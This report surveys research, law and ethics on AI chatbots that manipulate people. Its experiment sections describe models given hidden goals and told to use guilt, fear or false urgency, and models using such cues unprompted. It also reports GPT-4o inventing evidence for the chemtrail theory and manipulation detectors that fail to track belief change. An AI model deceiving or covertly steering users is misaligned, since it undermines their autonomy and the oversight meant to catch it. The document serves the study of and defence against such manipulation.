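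The 2026 US midterm campaigns give some idea of how many voters AI persuaders reach. Vector Political's 3 million texts led to about 35,000 conversations. If one in 25 of those conversations changed a vote, the rate Rand reported for the American experiment, that would be 1,400 votes across all the firm's campaigns. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people talked with his chatbot. At the same rate, he would have gained 16 votes.

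Vector also told CBS News that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, far longer than people talked in the experiments. But these are the company's figures for its own product, and voters who talk politics with a chatbot for an hour may be unusual. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports disagreement even within the political texting industry, where some people expect AI to transform campaigning and others think political texts will remain limited and annoying. Most states don't require campaigns to disclose that a chatbot is writing, but Parsi's campaign says it told voters at the start.

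These limits apply to persuaders who have to find an audience. A company whose chatbot or editing tool people already use has an audience, and no rival campaign takes part in the conversation. The low reply rates of campaign texts are therefore little guide to the effect a common slant in such a product could have. Competition between companies would help if their models had different slants, but in the Oxford study they mostly had the same one.

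## How researchers test for manipulation

To find out how often chatbots manipulate people, some researchers count manipulative tactics in what a chatbot writes, and others measure how much its users' beliefs change. One team has compared those changes with the changes that occur when citizens deliberate together. The choice of measure matters because a chatbot can look harmless on one and worrying on another.

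### Google DeepMind's definition and experiments

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, a model made by their employer, Google DeepMind. They follow El-Sayed and others (2024) in defining manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and the other person's autonomy. The manipulator bypasses or weakens that person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is a form of manipulation under this definition, as it is for Susser and colleagues.

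Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong in how someone is influenced, and by their definition all manipulation involves it, even manipulation that fails. Outcome harm is the damage from the changed belief or act. A chatbot that invents a deadline to sell a bad investment does process harm to everyone it tries this on, but outcome harm only to those who buy.

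Researchers measure a model's propensity to manipulate separately from its efficacy. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative techniques, which is a proxy for process harm. Efficacy is how much the model changes people's beliefs or behaviour, a proxy for outcome harm.

The team ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering three subjects in each of three countries (the UK, the US and India). In the policy experiments, participants rated their support for a proposal such as live facial recognition by the police. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

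- Explicit steering: the model had a hidden goal, such as winning the participant over to the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.
- Non-explicit steering: the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive the participant or make things up.
- Control: participants read a set of cards that favoured one side, and did not talk with a model.

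The control condition is unusual because the cards were also meant to persuade. These experiments therefore measure how much more a one-sided conversation influences people than one-sided reading does, and their results aren't comparable with the belief shifts in studies whose control group chatted about travel.

### Counting manipulative cues

To measure propensity, the researchers had another LLM judge whether each of the model's replies contained any of eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their surroundings (such as the news media), making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. They did this only for the policy conversations, the subject on which they had checked the LLM's judgments.

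Under explicit steering, 30.3% of replies contained at least one cue. Under non-explicit steering, 8.8% did, although nobody had asked for them. A share of replies can make the cues sound rarer than they are for users. If each of five replies independently had an 8.8% chance of containing a cue, 37% of conversations would contain at least one. (The true share is probably lower, since cues are likely to cluster in particular conversations.)

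The judge was reliable only when the answer was obvious. It agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear examples, but on a set of harder cases it matched human raters 57.3% of the time, not much better than chance. The low figure may not mean the judge was wrong, because experts who labelled a small sample of the harder cases agreed only weakly with the judge and not at all with laypeople. There may be no settled boundary between a realistic warning and an appeal to fear.

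The choice of cues affects the result even more. Most of the eight are forms of pressure or emotional trickery. The list omits flattery, invented statistics, true facts selected to mislead, and hidden goals, although the model had a hidden goal in both steering conditions. On Susser and colleagues' hidden-influence account, that goal could make nearly every conversation in both groups an attempt at manipulation. The same transcripts could therefore yield a rate of 8.8% or close to 100%.

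### Changes in belief and behaviour

The researchers counted a view as strengthened if a participant moved at least halfway to the nearer end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. They counted it as reversed if a participant crossed the midpoint to the side the model or the cards favoured. The percentages below come from the participant counts that Akbulut and colleagues report.

| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
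|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: view reversed | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: gave part of a bonus | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: preference strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: preference reversed | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: invested part of a bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: preference strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
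| Health: preference reversed | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: gave up part of a bonus for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Beliefs changed more than behaviour did. The model led more people to sign petitions and invest their bonus than the cards did, but the differences in donations and in people trying the supplements could have been due to chance.

The paper concludes that manipulation was most effective in finance and least effective in health, though the researchers acknowledge that this partly reflects the cards used for comparison. The explicitly steered model strengthened preferences more often in health (59%) than in finance (49%). But the health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, did so 58% of the time, compared with 17% for the finance cards. In finance, participants who talked with the model were therefore about three times as likely to strengthen their preference as those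 shown the cards. The researchers report this as an odds ratio of 4.76, which is easy to misread as "nearly five times as likely".

Results from one country didn't carry over well to another either. Indian participants differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every measure. In policy and health, they were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to act.

These results don't show that participants were harmed. A participant whom the model persuades to choose the stable fund may be no worse off, and the funds are fictional. The researchers could not ethically have caused anything like the "significant harm" specified in the EU's AI Act, so they use changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for harm.

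### More manipulative cues without more persuasion

In the policy experiments, explicit steering made the model use manipulative cues more than three times as often, but the model's effect on people's views was about the same. It strengthened 56% of views with explicit steering, compared with 55% without it, and reversed 49%, compared with 46%. The experiments could have missed a difference of five or six percentage points, but persuasion evidently did not rise anywhere near threefold. The paper concludes that how often a model uses manipulative cues does not consistently predict how effectively it changes people's views.

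People were less likely to adopt the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned an out-group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons they made. The model may also have appealed to fear more often when participants were already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped a little.

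The qualifier "consistently" matters because in health, explicit steering reversed 55% of preferences and non-explicit steering only 41%, a difference well beyond chance. Manipulation may work better on supplements than on policy. Or the non-explicit model may simply have been dull on health, since participants found it repetitive and not very helpful. Nobody measured the cues in those conversations, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

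Akbulut and colleagues call their main outcome "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because, when a participant reads both a good argument and an appeal to guilt, their belief measures can't show which one changed his mind. The closest measure of manipulative efficacy in these experiments is the gap between the two steering conditions, which was between zero and a few percentage points in the policy experiments.

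### Advice from a chatbot with a hidden interest

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked 1,035 people in the US and the UK to pick an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and discuss it with GPT-4o. The researchers gave the model a hidden incentive in two-thirds of the experimental groups and none in the rest. Some of the incentives were harmful to the user, such as promoting risky investments, and others were benign. In half of all the groups, the model also knew the participant's personality, values and circumstances.

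Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Their ratings moved by 15.7 points on average. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 13 points achieved by the AI that beat champion debaters, because Shen and colleagues counted movement in either direction, averaged over all the groups, and did not subtract the change in a control group. The median change was close to zero, and the changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points. If ratings had changed at random by that much, with no overall influence from the chatbot, the average movement would have been about 18 points.

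The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high among participants whose chatbot had a hidden harmful incentive. This comparison supports the claim that the chatbots steered people, but it doesn't show by how many points.

The researchers then checked whether manipulation detectors could identify the conversations that changed people's beliefs. They took instructions from earlier research on detecting lies, manipulative tactics and unethical persuasion, and had GPT-4o use them to score every conversation. Nearly all the scores were unrelated to the size of the belief change, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The one exception was a simple rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, with a correlation of only 0.14.

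Shen and colleagues rightly say that this doesn't make the detectors bad at detecting manipulative language, which is a different task from predicting its effect. The test also counted someone who saw through the chatbot and moved 20 points away from its goal the same as someone who moved 20 points towards it, so even a detector of effective manipulation would have had trouble.

Asking LLMs directly to predict each participant's final rating worked better. Across four models, the predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, and knowing the participant's personality and background didn't reliably help. But the predictions were still too inaccurate for a company to use them to decide which of its users had been led astray. Predicting no change for anyone would have been wrong by 15.7 points on average. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, was wrong by 14.3 points, and the other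 three were negligibly better than predicting no change, or no better at all.

Human raters also had difficulty labeling the chatbot's tactics. Two trained annotators chose the same label for only 55% of the replies they both read. They agreed much more on whether the chatbot was pursuing a hidden incentive, though they rated only 17 conversations on that question. If this result holds in a larger sample, the hidden-influence account may be easier to apply than accounts that depend on identifying tactics, at least when researchers know what the hidden incentive was.

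Researchers can also test for hidden influence by exposing it, as Orchinik and Rand did with their general warning. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that highlights manipulative phrases as a conversation unfolds, names the tactic and states the chatbot's hidden incentive. Of the 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful aim, those who saw these disclosures moved 78% less towards that aim, a larger reduction than the 48% that the general warning achieved. But the interface exposed the aim and the tactics together, and also explained how they could harm the user, so we don't know which part people responded to. Some may simply have been reluctant to report agreeing with a chatbot that the interface had just labelled manipulative.

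### Comparing chatbots with citizens' deliberation

A large belief shift isn't bad if people have learned something. *DeliberationBench* is an attempt to separate good shifts from bad ones without deciding which opinions are correct. Its standard is the deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, then survey them again.

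Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbot design. They had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1). Three-quarters of the participants talked about one of these subjects, and the rest talked about travel. In the policy conversations, the models' only instruction was not to reveal their name or company.

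Proposals that had gained support among the deliberating citizens also tended to gain support among people who talked with a chatbot. The association was statistically significant both for the political proposals and for those about chatbots, but there was no sign of it in the group that talked about travel. Its absence in that group rules out some mundane explanations, such as extreme opinions drifting back towards the middle when people answer twice. The association may still have been weak, since weak associations can also be statistically significant.

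The conversations differed from deliberation in one respect. The polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale, but the chatbots left it essentially unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that sycophancy may be the reason, because a chatbot is less likely to contradict someone than a stranger from the other party is.

The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate and enjoyable than the others on most measures. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that one company's model is pulling its users in an unusual direction, but all the models could still share a slant, which is what Tsirtsis and colleagues found when they had models edit posts.

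### Whether resemblance to a fair process is enough

The argument behind the benchmark is that deliberative polls are a fair way for people to change their minds. Participants hear from several sides, learn about the subject and change their views, if at all, for reasons they accept. If chatbots shift people's views in the same direction as the polls do, that is some evidence that the chatbots' influence is fair too.

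Hewitt and colleagues call this a procedural benchmark, but they compare results rather than procedures. Suppose deliberation raises support for wind power because people learn what it costs. A chatbot that raised support by the same amount by inventing an endorsement from a famous scientist would get a perfect score, even though, on the trickery account, it would have manipulated everyone who believed the endorsement. The researchers accept that very different mechanisms can produce similar results, and they warn developers not to train models to match the polls.

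The comparison also averages over many people, so it could miss manipulation of a few. For example, Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that encouraged harmful behaviour mainly in the gullible 2% of its simulated users, too few to change the average much.

If a chatbot consistently moved people away from the conclusions that informed citizens reach, researchers should find out why. The difference might not be due to manipulation, because the chatbot might have better or newer information than the citizens had. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one at a time and being most suspicious of those that benefit the company that made the model.

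They also concede that the standard has weaknesses. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is completely neutral. If the experts and the models' training text lean the same way, the two will match for that reason alone. The ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration.

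### Tests without human subjects

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, and developers want results before they release a model, so many tests use only text. In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played users with particular worries and weaknesses in 1,000 scenarios, from loneliness to choosing a pension investment. Thirteen models each played the assistant for four turns, and another copy of GPT-4o scored the conversations from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies.

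Such tests are useful for comparing models. Four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150, significantly more than the other nine. GPT-5.4 was about as capable as these four but scored lower, so capable models evidently don't have to be manipulative. The researchers could also test things that would be unethical to try on real people, such as telling a model to make a lonely user more dependent on it.

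But these scores can't show that anyone would have changed their mind. Yue and colleagues report that users simulated by GPT-4o resisted less when the assistant was more manipulative, with a very strong correlation of −0.89. They acknowledge, however, that simulated users may lack the irrationality and stubbornness of real ones. In Shen and colleagues' study of real people, the output of manipulation detectors had almost no relation to how far participants' beliefs moved.

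The measured rate of manipulative replies may depend on who the model is talking to. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the share of replies containing manipulative cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering and from 8.8% to 22.3% under non-explicit steering. They attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave.

### One conversation scored three ways

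Suppose the man who opposes new nuclear power stations lives in the US, and an energy company has secretly told his chatbot to promote them. The chatbot sends him six replies. Five give accurate facts in favour of nuclear power, and one tells him that opponents like him are condemning their grandchildren to blackouts. His support rises from 35 to 45. Suppose also that many people have had much the same conversation with much the same result, and that citizens in a deliberative poll became more favourable to nuclear power as well. (One of the 65 proposals in *DeliberationBench* is indeed about encouraging a new generation of nuclear plants.)

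| Measure | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues' manipulative cues | One reply in six (17%) | Some manipulation |
| Akbulut and colleagues' reversed views | None, because 45 is still below the midpoint | No effect |
| Shen and colleagues' belief change | 10 points | A moderate effect, of unknown cause |
| Hewitt and colleagues' comparison with deliberation | Same direction as the citizens | Probably good influence |

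If the company removed the remark about grandchildren, the cue count would fall to zero. The man might well still end up at 45, since the facts probably accounted for most of the change in his view. The conversation would then pass both the test for manipulative language and the comparison with deliberation, although the company would still be secretly using the chatbot to change his mind.

Suppose a different chatbot has no instructions about nuclear power but gives the same five factual replies. It would get identical scores on every measure in the table. On the hidden-influence account, only the first chatbot's influence is manipulation, but the difference is in the system prompt, which these measures don't cover. An auditor applying that account would need to see the company's instructions as well as the conversation.

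## What laws and developers' rules forbid

The European Union's ban on manipulative AI, in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, covers only influence that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An energy company that secretly instructs a chatbot to promote nuclear power would therefore probably not break the ban, even though this would be manipulation under the hidden-influence account. EU consumer law has no such harm threshold, but it protects people only as customers. AI developers' own rules cover more kinds of influence, though developers largely enforce those rules themselves.

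### The conditions of the EU ban

The European Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques. Manipulative and deceptive ones came in through amendments by the European Parliament, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Since February 2025, companies may not offer or use an AI system in the EU if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
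2. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group.
3. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
4. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine for breaking the AI Act's ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because no other breach of the Act carries a heavier fine, *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* recommends reading the ban narrowly. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

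Together, the three kinds of technique cover most of the marks of manipulation that philosophers have proposed. Subliminal techniques are hidden by definition. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, which gives people bad reasons. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or psychological weaknesses. A technique can count as manipulative even if people notice it but can't resist it, so some forms of pressure qualify.

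The European Commission reads "purposefully" as covering manipulative techniques that no human intended, although the word seems to require an intention. A system might, for instance, have learned them from its training data or because they earned good ratings from users. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot fits that description. The condition about distorting behaviour doesn't require an intention either, since the effect is enough.

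Developers have a defence when the behaviour is "merely incidental" and they have taken suitable precautions. Similarly, a chatbot that sometimes makes things up may not count as deceptive if its developer has warned users and added safeguards. The Commission doesn't extend this leniency to chatbots intended for or used in sensitive areas such as health, education and elections. A chatbot that gave European voters the wrong registration deadline would therefore be harder to excuse than one that got a film's release date wrong.

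### A belief shift that the ban does not reach

In Costello and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o used made-up evidence to convince a participant of the chemtrail theory. This is one of the best candidates for manipulation among documented belief shifts. The EU AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so suppose instead that a company had offered the same chatbot to the European public.

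| Condition | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The chatbot invented evidence, as its instructions allowed | Yes |
| Distorted behaviour | The chatbot's aim was to change a belief, and nobody observed any behaviour | Doubtful |
| Impaired ability to decide | The participant was badly misinformed about the subject | Probably |
| A different decision | The participant only rated a statement | No |
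| Significant harm | None occurred, and none was obviously likely | No |

Beliefs are relevant to the ban because the Commission includes "opinion- and belief-formation" in its explanation of what it means to impair someone's ability to decide. But the Act also requires a decision that follows from the impairment, so a belief that leads to no decision isn't enough. Even if making up one's mind about chemtrails counted as a decision, the ban still wouldn't apply, because the case lacks the required harm.

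The ban can apply before any harm has happened. If the chatbot had used invented evidence to convince parents that a vaccine was poisonous, a regulator could argue that some would refuse it and that their children would probably fall ill. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that encourages users to exercise hard without resting or drinking water. The ban applies if some users could reasonably be expected to follow this advice and have a heart attack, even if the developer never intended it. The ban does not apply if the developer took suitable precautions.

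Political persuasion is a harder case because voting is clearly a decision. Suppose a chatbot uses false claims to get someone to vote for Baker instead of Adams. The main harms the Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and voting for Baker does not normally cause the voter any of these. The guidelines also mention harm to society, including to democracy, but mainly as something that may accompany the listed harms.

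The ban is hard to apply to small influences that add up. The number of people affected can help make a harm significant, but the guidelines also require the effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". A slant that moves each of a million voters by half a point would not meet that standard, even if it decided an election. Tsirtsis and colleagues see this kind of gap for posts edited by AI.

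### Groups of people and vulnerable people

The ban refers to "a group of persons", but it doesn't treat a group such as an electorate as having its own judgement. In its guidelines, the European Commission asks regulators to consider whether a system that affects a group would impair the decisions of an average member. This test could miss a chatbot that misleads only a few gullible users, so the Commission also lets regulators consider particular individuals, especially when the influence is personalised.

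A neighbouring ban, Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. It too requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but regulators don't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because these people may already find it harder to make one.

Loneliness doesn't count as a social situation under Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can be lonely. A companion app that exploits it could therefore be prohibited only under the general ban. The Commission gives the example of an app that makes users emotionally dependent and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. An app that is merely designed to seem human and keep people engaged is allowed if it isn't likely to do serious harm. The apps that De Freitas and colleagues studied could be banned or allowed, depending on how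 their pleas affect real users.

### Lawful persuasion

The ban doesn't apply to what the Commission calls lawful persuasion. According to the guidelines, such persuasion is open about the AI system's purpose, gives relevant and accurate information, and helps people weigh it for themselves. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation, by contrast, is covert "in most cases" and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense.

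By that description, the energy company's chatbot isn't engaged in lawful persuasion, because its users don't know its aim. But much influence that doesn't qualify as lawful persuasion isn't banned either. Under the guidelines, for example, a therapeutic chatbot may use subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. A language course may also use them to help people learn faster, if the learners know about it and agree.

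Under the guidelines, the language course isn't manipulative, because its students have consented. The smokers may not have consented, and the Commission lists their chatbot among manipulative, deceptive or exploitative systems that do too little harm to be banned. Susser and colleagues would say that hidden influence on smokers still harms their decision-making, even if it improves their health. The ban does not apply when that is the only harm.

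### Consumer law and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

EU consumer law already forbids misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to affect a purchase or a similar decision, even if they cause no significant harm. It can also cover paltering, since the Court of Justice has held that a business can mislead people with accurate information by presenting it in a way that distorts their decision.

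On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed to replace the main directive in this area with a Digital Fairness Act. The proposal would forbid businesses from designing or running online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Digital Services Act already has a similarly worded rule, but it applies only to online platforms, while the new one would cover any business that deals with consumers through an online interface.

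The proposed Digital Fairness Act counts continuing to use a service as a decision that the law protects, according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues' *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026). A companion app that makes a user feel guilty about saying goodbye would thus be influencing a relevant decision, even if the user never spends money. The proposal would also let adults switch off certain features that encourage excessive use, including "simulated relationships", according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

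Some members of the European Parliament think an opt-out puts the burden on the wrong people. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak called offering only an opt-out a "historic mistake", and the Social Democrats want addictive features to stay off until users explicitly agree to them, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Their objection seems especially strong for companion apps, because the people most attached to a simulated relationship are probably the least likely to switch it off.

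Another provision concerns AI agents that buy things for people. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), if an agent's provider gets paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm the purchase. This matches the hidden-influence account because the rule targets the undisclosed interest, whether or not the recommendation is bad. The rule would cover chatbots like those in Shen and colleagues' experiment only if they could also conclude contracts.

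It is less clear whether the general ban on manipulative interfaces would apply to what a chatbot writes. The proposal's examples include false claims that a product has nearly sold out, which a chatbot could easily make. But a chatbot that changes someone's view of nuclear power has not influenced a purchase, so this law probably wouldn't cover the energy company either.

The proposal had no legislative timetable as of 25 November 2026, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). A&O Shearman put the average length of negotiations on such proposals at 17 months, and the rules would apply a year after entering into force. If these negotiations take that long, the rules would apply from about spring 2029, and Parliament and the member states may change them before then.

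### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Cass Sunstein defends a right not to be manipulated. He understands manipulation roughly as trickery that fails to respect people's capacity to reflect and deliberate, so his view is closest to the trickery account. In an earlier paper, *Manipulation as Theft*, he argued that people with very different moral views should accept a moral right not to be manipulated. He was more cautious about a general legal right, because a law against manipulation as such could easily be vague and forbid too much.

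His solution was to begin with particular practices, especially those that trick people out of their money. An approximate definition of manipulation is enough for this, because lawmakers need it only to recognise the clearest cases. Once they have listed those, a business can obey the law without a theory of manipulation.

The Digital Fairness Act partly follows this approach. Alongside its general ban, it lists ten manipulative interface designs, by Jones Day's count, that would always be illegal, and the Commission could add more without a new law. Lists are less suited to chatbots, though. A web page shows the same countdown clock to everyone, but an LLM can word its appeal differently in every conversation. A regulator would therefore have to describe the kind of appeal in general terms, which would bring back the vagueness that Sunstein wants to avoid.

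### The code for general-purpose models

The AI Act also places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Harmful manipulation is one of four systemic risks that developers must assess under the code, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The code describes harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

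The code's definition therefore covers two things that Article 5 largely misses. A distorted belief can meet the definition even if no decision follows, and the size of the target population counts. But the code calls on developers to assess and reduce a risk, and does not forbid any particular conversation. The definition also depends heavily on what counts as "distortion", because the methods it lists include persuasion, which may be honest. A developer still has to decide when honest persuasion of millions of people would distort their beliefs.

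### What developers forbid their models to do

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets capability thresholds at which the company expects to need stronger safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

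This threshold mainly concerns the size of the influence and the damage it could do, so it does not directly rely on any of the four marks. A companion app that made its users feel slightly guilty every evening would not reach it. Akbulut and colleagues, at the same company, use a quite different definition, which covers such small harms and even failed attempts.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it would instead handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. The original 2023 framework had treated persuasion as one of a few dangerous capabilities to be measured before release, and OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk in this category in 2024.

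The Model Spec, which sets out the rules for model behaviour, forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, by concealing relevant facts or by selectively emphasising some viewpoints. The objection to selective emphasis resembles Breakey's account of rational manipulation. Because an agenda implies intention, the rule fits a model that promotes its own cause better than it fits the apparently unplanned slant in ChatGPT's election answers.

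Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to behave. It forbids influencing people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which is close to Noggle's idea that an emotion should suit the situation. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a sign that something has probably gone wrong.

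The constitution also limits operators, who can give Claude a persona and restrict it to certain topics but may not turn it against its users' interests, for example through false urgency or by exploiting their emotions. This rule, like Barnhill's definition, depends on whether the influence goes against the target's interests. It is hard to say whether secretly promoting nuclear power would violate it, since a user may be no worse off for supporting nuclear power. The rule about disclosure is more relevant, because the company's plan depends on users not knowing who wrote the instructions.

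These prohibitions concern how Claude itself influences the people it talks to. They don't apply if a man asks it to write a message that guilt-trips his sister, so Claude has to weigh the likely harm to her. The EU ban wouldn't stop him from sending it either, because the Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

A model may also fail to follow its developer's rules. Sharma and colleagues found Claude validating delusions in conversations that took place a month before Anthropic published the constitution, so their findings don't show how well the constitution works. Testing that would require repeating the study on conversations with later models.

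## When manipulation is wrong, and whether the word is needed

Many people would think the energy company with the secretly instructed chatbot wrongs its users, even if it breaks no law. Whether it wrongs them depends on when manipulation is wrong and why. Philosophers disagree about both, and some think we could judge such cases better without the word "manipulation".

### Always wrong, outweighed or excused

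The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Irving, an interrogator who could manipulate Tonya into revealing where her bomb is. If manipulation were wrong whatever the consequences, Irving should let the bomb go off instead. Kant notoriously took a similar position on lying, and the encyclopedia entry describes both views as unappealing.

A milder view is that manipulation is always wrong to some degree (philosophers say "pro tanto" wrong), but that other considerations can outweigh this, as saving a city's inhabitants easily does. On this view, Irving still has a moral reason to avoid manipulation, so he should use honest argument if that would also get Tonya to talk. Others hold that manipulation is only presumptively wrong. If the presumption fails in Tonya's case, Irving has no moral reason to prefer honest argument, even if it would also work.

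Marcia Baron has defended a combination of the two. In some settings, such as plays and games, there may be nothing wrong with misdirecting people or playing on their emotions. In other settings, manipulation is wrong to some degree but can be justified, for instance if nothing less objectionable would prevent a great harm. On this view, a chatbot that lies to a user while playing the murderer in a detective game needs no justification for lying.

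### A chatbot that means well

Tonya's plan is so terrible that almost any explanation of why manipulation is wrong can excuse Irving. A chatbot that secretly helps the person it influences is a harder case.

Suppose a woman with diabetes has begun skipping insulin doses because she believes cinnamon can replace insulin. The belief is false and could kill her. She plans her meals with a chatbot run by a health charity. The charity has instructed the chatbot to change her mind without telling her that it is trying to. Whenever cinnamon comes up, the chatbot mentions something slightly unpleasant in the same reply, and whenever insulin comes up, something reassuring. It says nothing false, but it never gives her evidence. After some weeks, she stops skipping doses and can't say what changed her mind.

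This might not work in practice, since Kalla's stealth chatbot hardly changed anyone's views. But in this case the woman ends up with a better belief through a method she would probably resent, whereas objectionable methods and worse beliefs usually go together.

### Harm to the target

Manipulation often leaves people worse off, which makes it worse. But the charity may have saved the woman's life. If harm to the target were the only thing wrong with manipulation, the charity would have done nothing wrong, not even a minor wrong outweighed by the benefit. According to the encyclopedia entry, few philosophers, if any, would accept this. People also argue about whether well-meant nudges are wrongfully manipulative even when they agree that the nudges help.

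A wartime story that Sunstein takes from the philosopher John Rawls shows that people can object to influence meant to help them. A Lutheran pastor told Rawls's fellow soldiers that God aimed their bullets at the Japanese and protected them from Japanese fire. Rawls assumed that the pastor knew this was false and only wanted to comfort the men. This made him very angry, though the sermon may well have comforted some of them. Sunstein thinks Rawls was angry because the pastor had treated the soldiers with contempt.

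A less direct argument also appeals to welfare. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, points out that manipulators replace people's choices with their own, although those people probably know their own situation better. This argument is weaker than usual in the woman's case, because the charity knows more about insulin than she does, but she may know something important that the charity doesn't. If she had started skipping doses because they made her blood sugar drop dangerously, an open conversation could have revealed this, whereas the hidden method would just have put her back on the same dose. A charity that used the method on thousands of people would probably harm some of them in this way.

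### Loss of autonomy

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation is wrong because it harms autonomy. The encyclopedia entry tests this with another story about Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her, which seems to support her autonomy. Yet an honest way to help would have been better, so something still seems wrong with what he did.

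A defender of the autonomy explanation can say that Irving reduces Tonya's autonomy for a moment but increases it over her life. On this view, his tactic is wrong to some degree but right on balance. The same could be true of the charity. The woman wants to stay healthy, and the chatbot helps her do so, although she doesn't fully make one decision for herself.

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that autonomy has little to do with why manipulation is wrong. Manipulators usually rely on their targets to make their own choices, so she thinks they don't take away anyone's autonomy. She also denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation, since much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which people often encourage in each other through manipulation. On Buss's view, the woman with diabetes chose for herself to take her insulin, and she might be glad of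 what the charity did if she found out.

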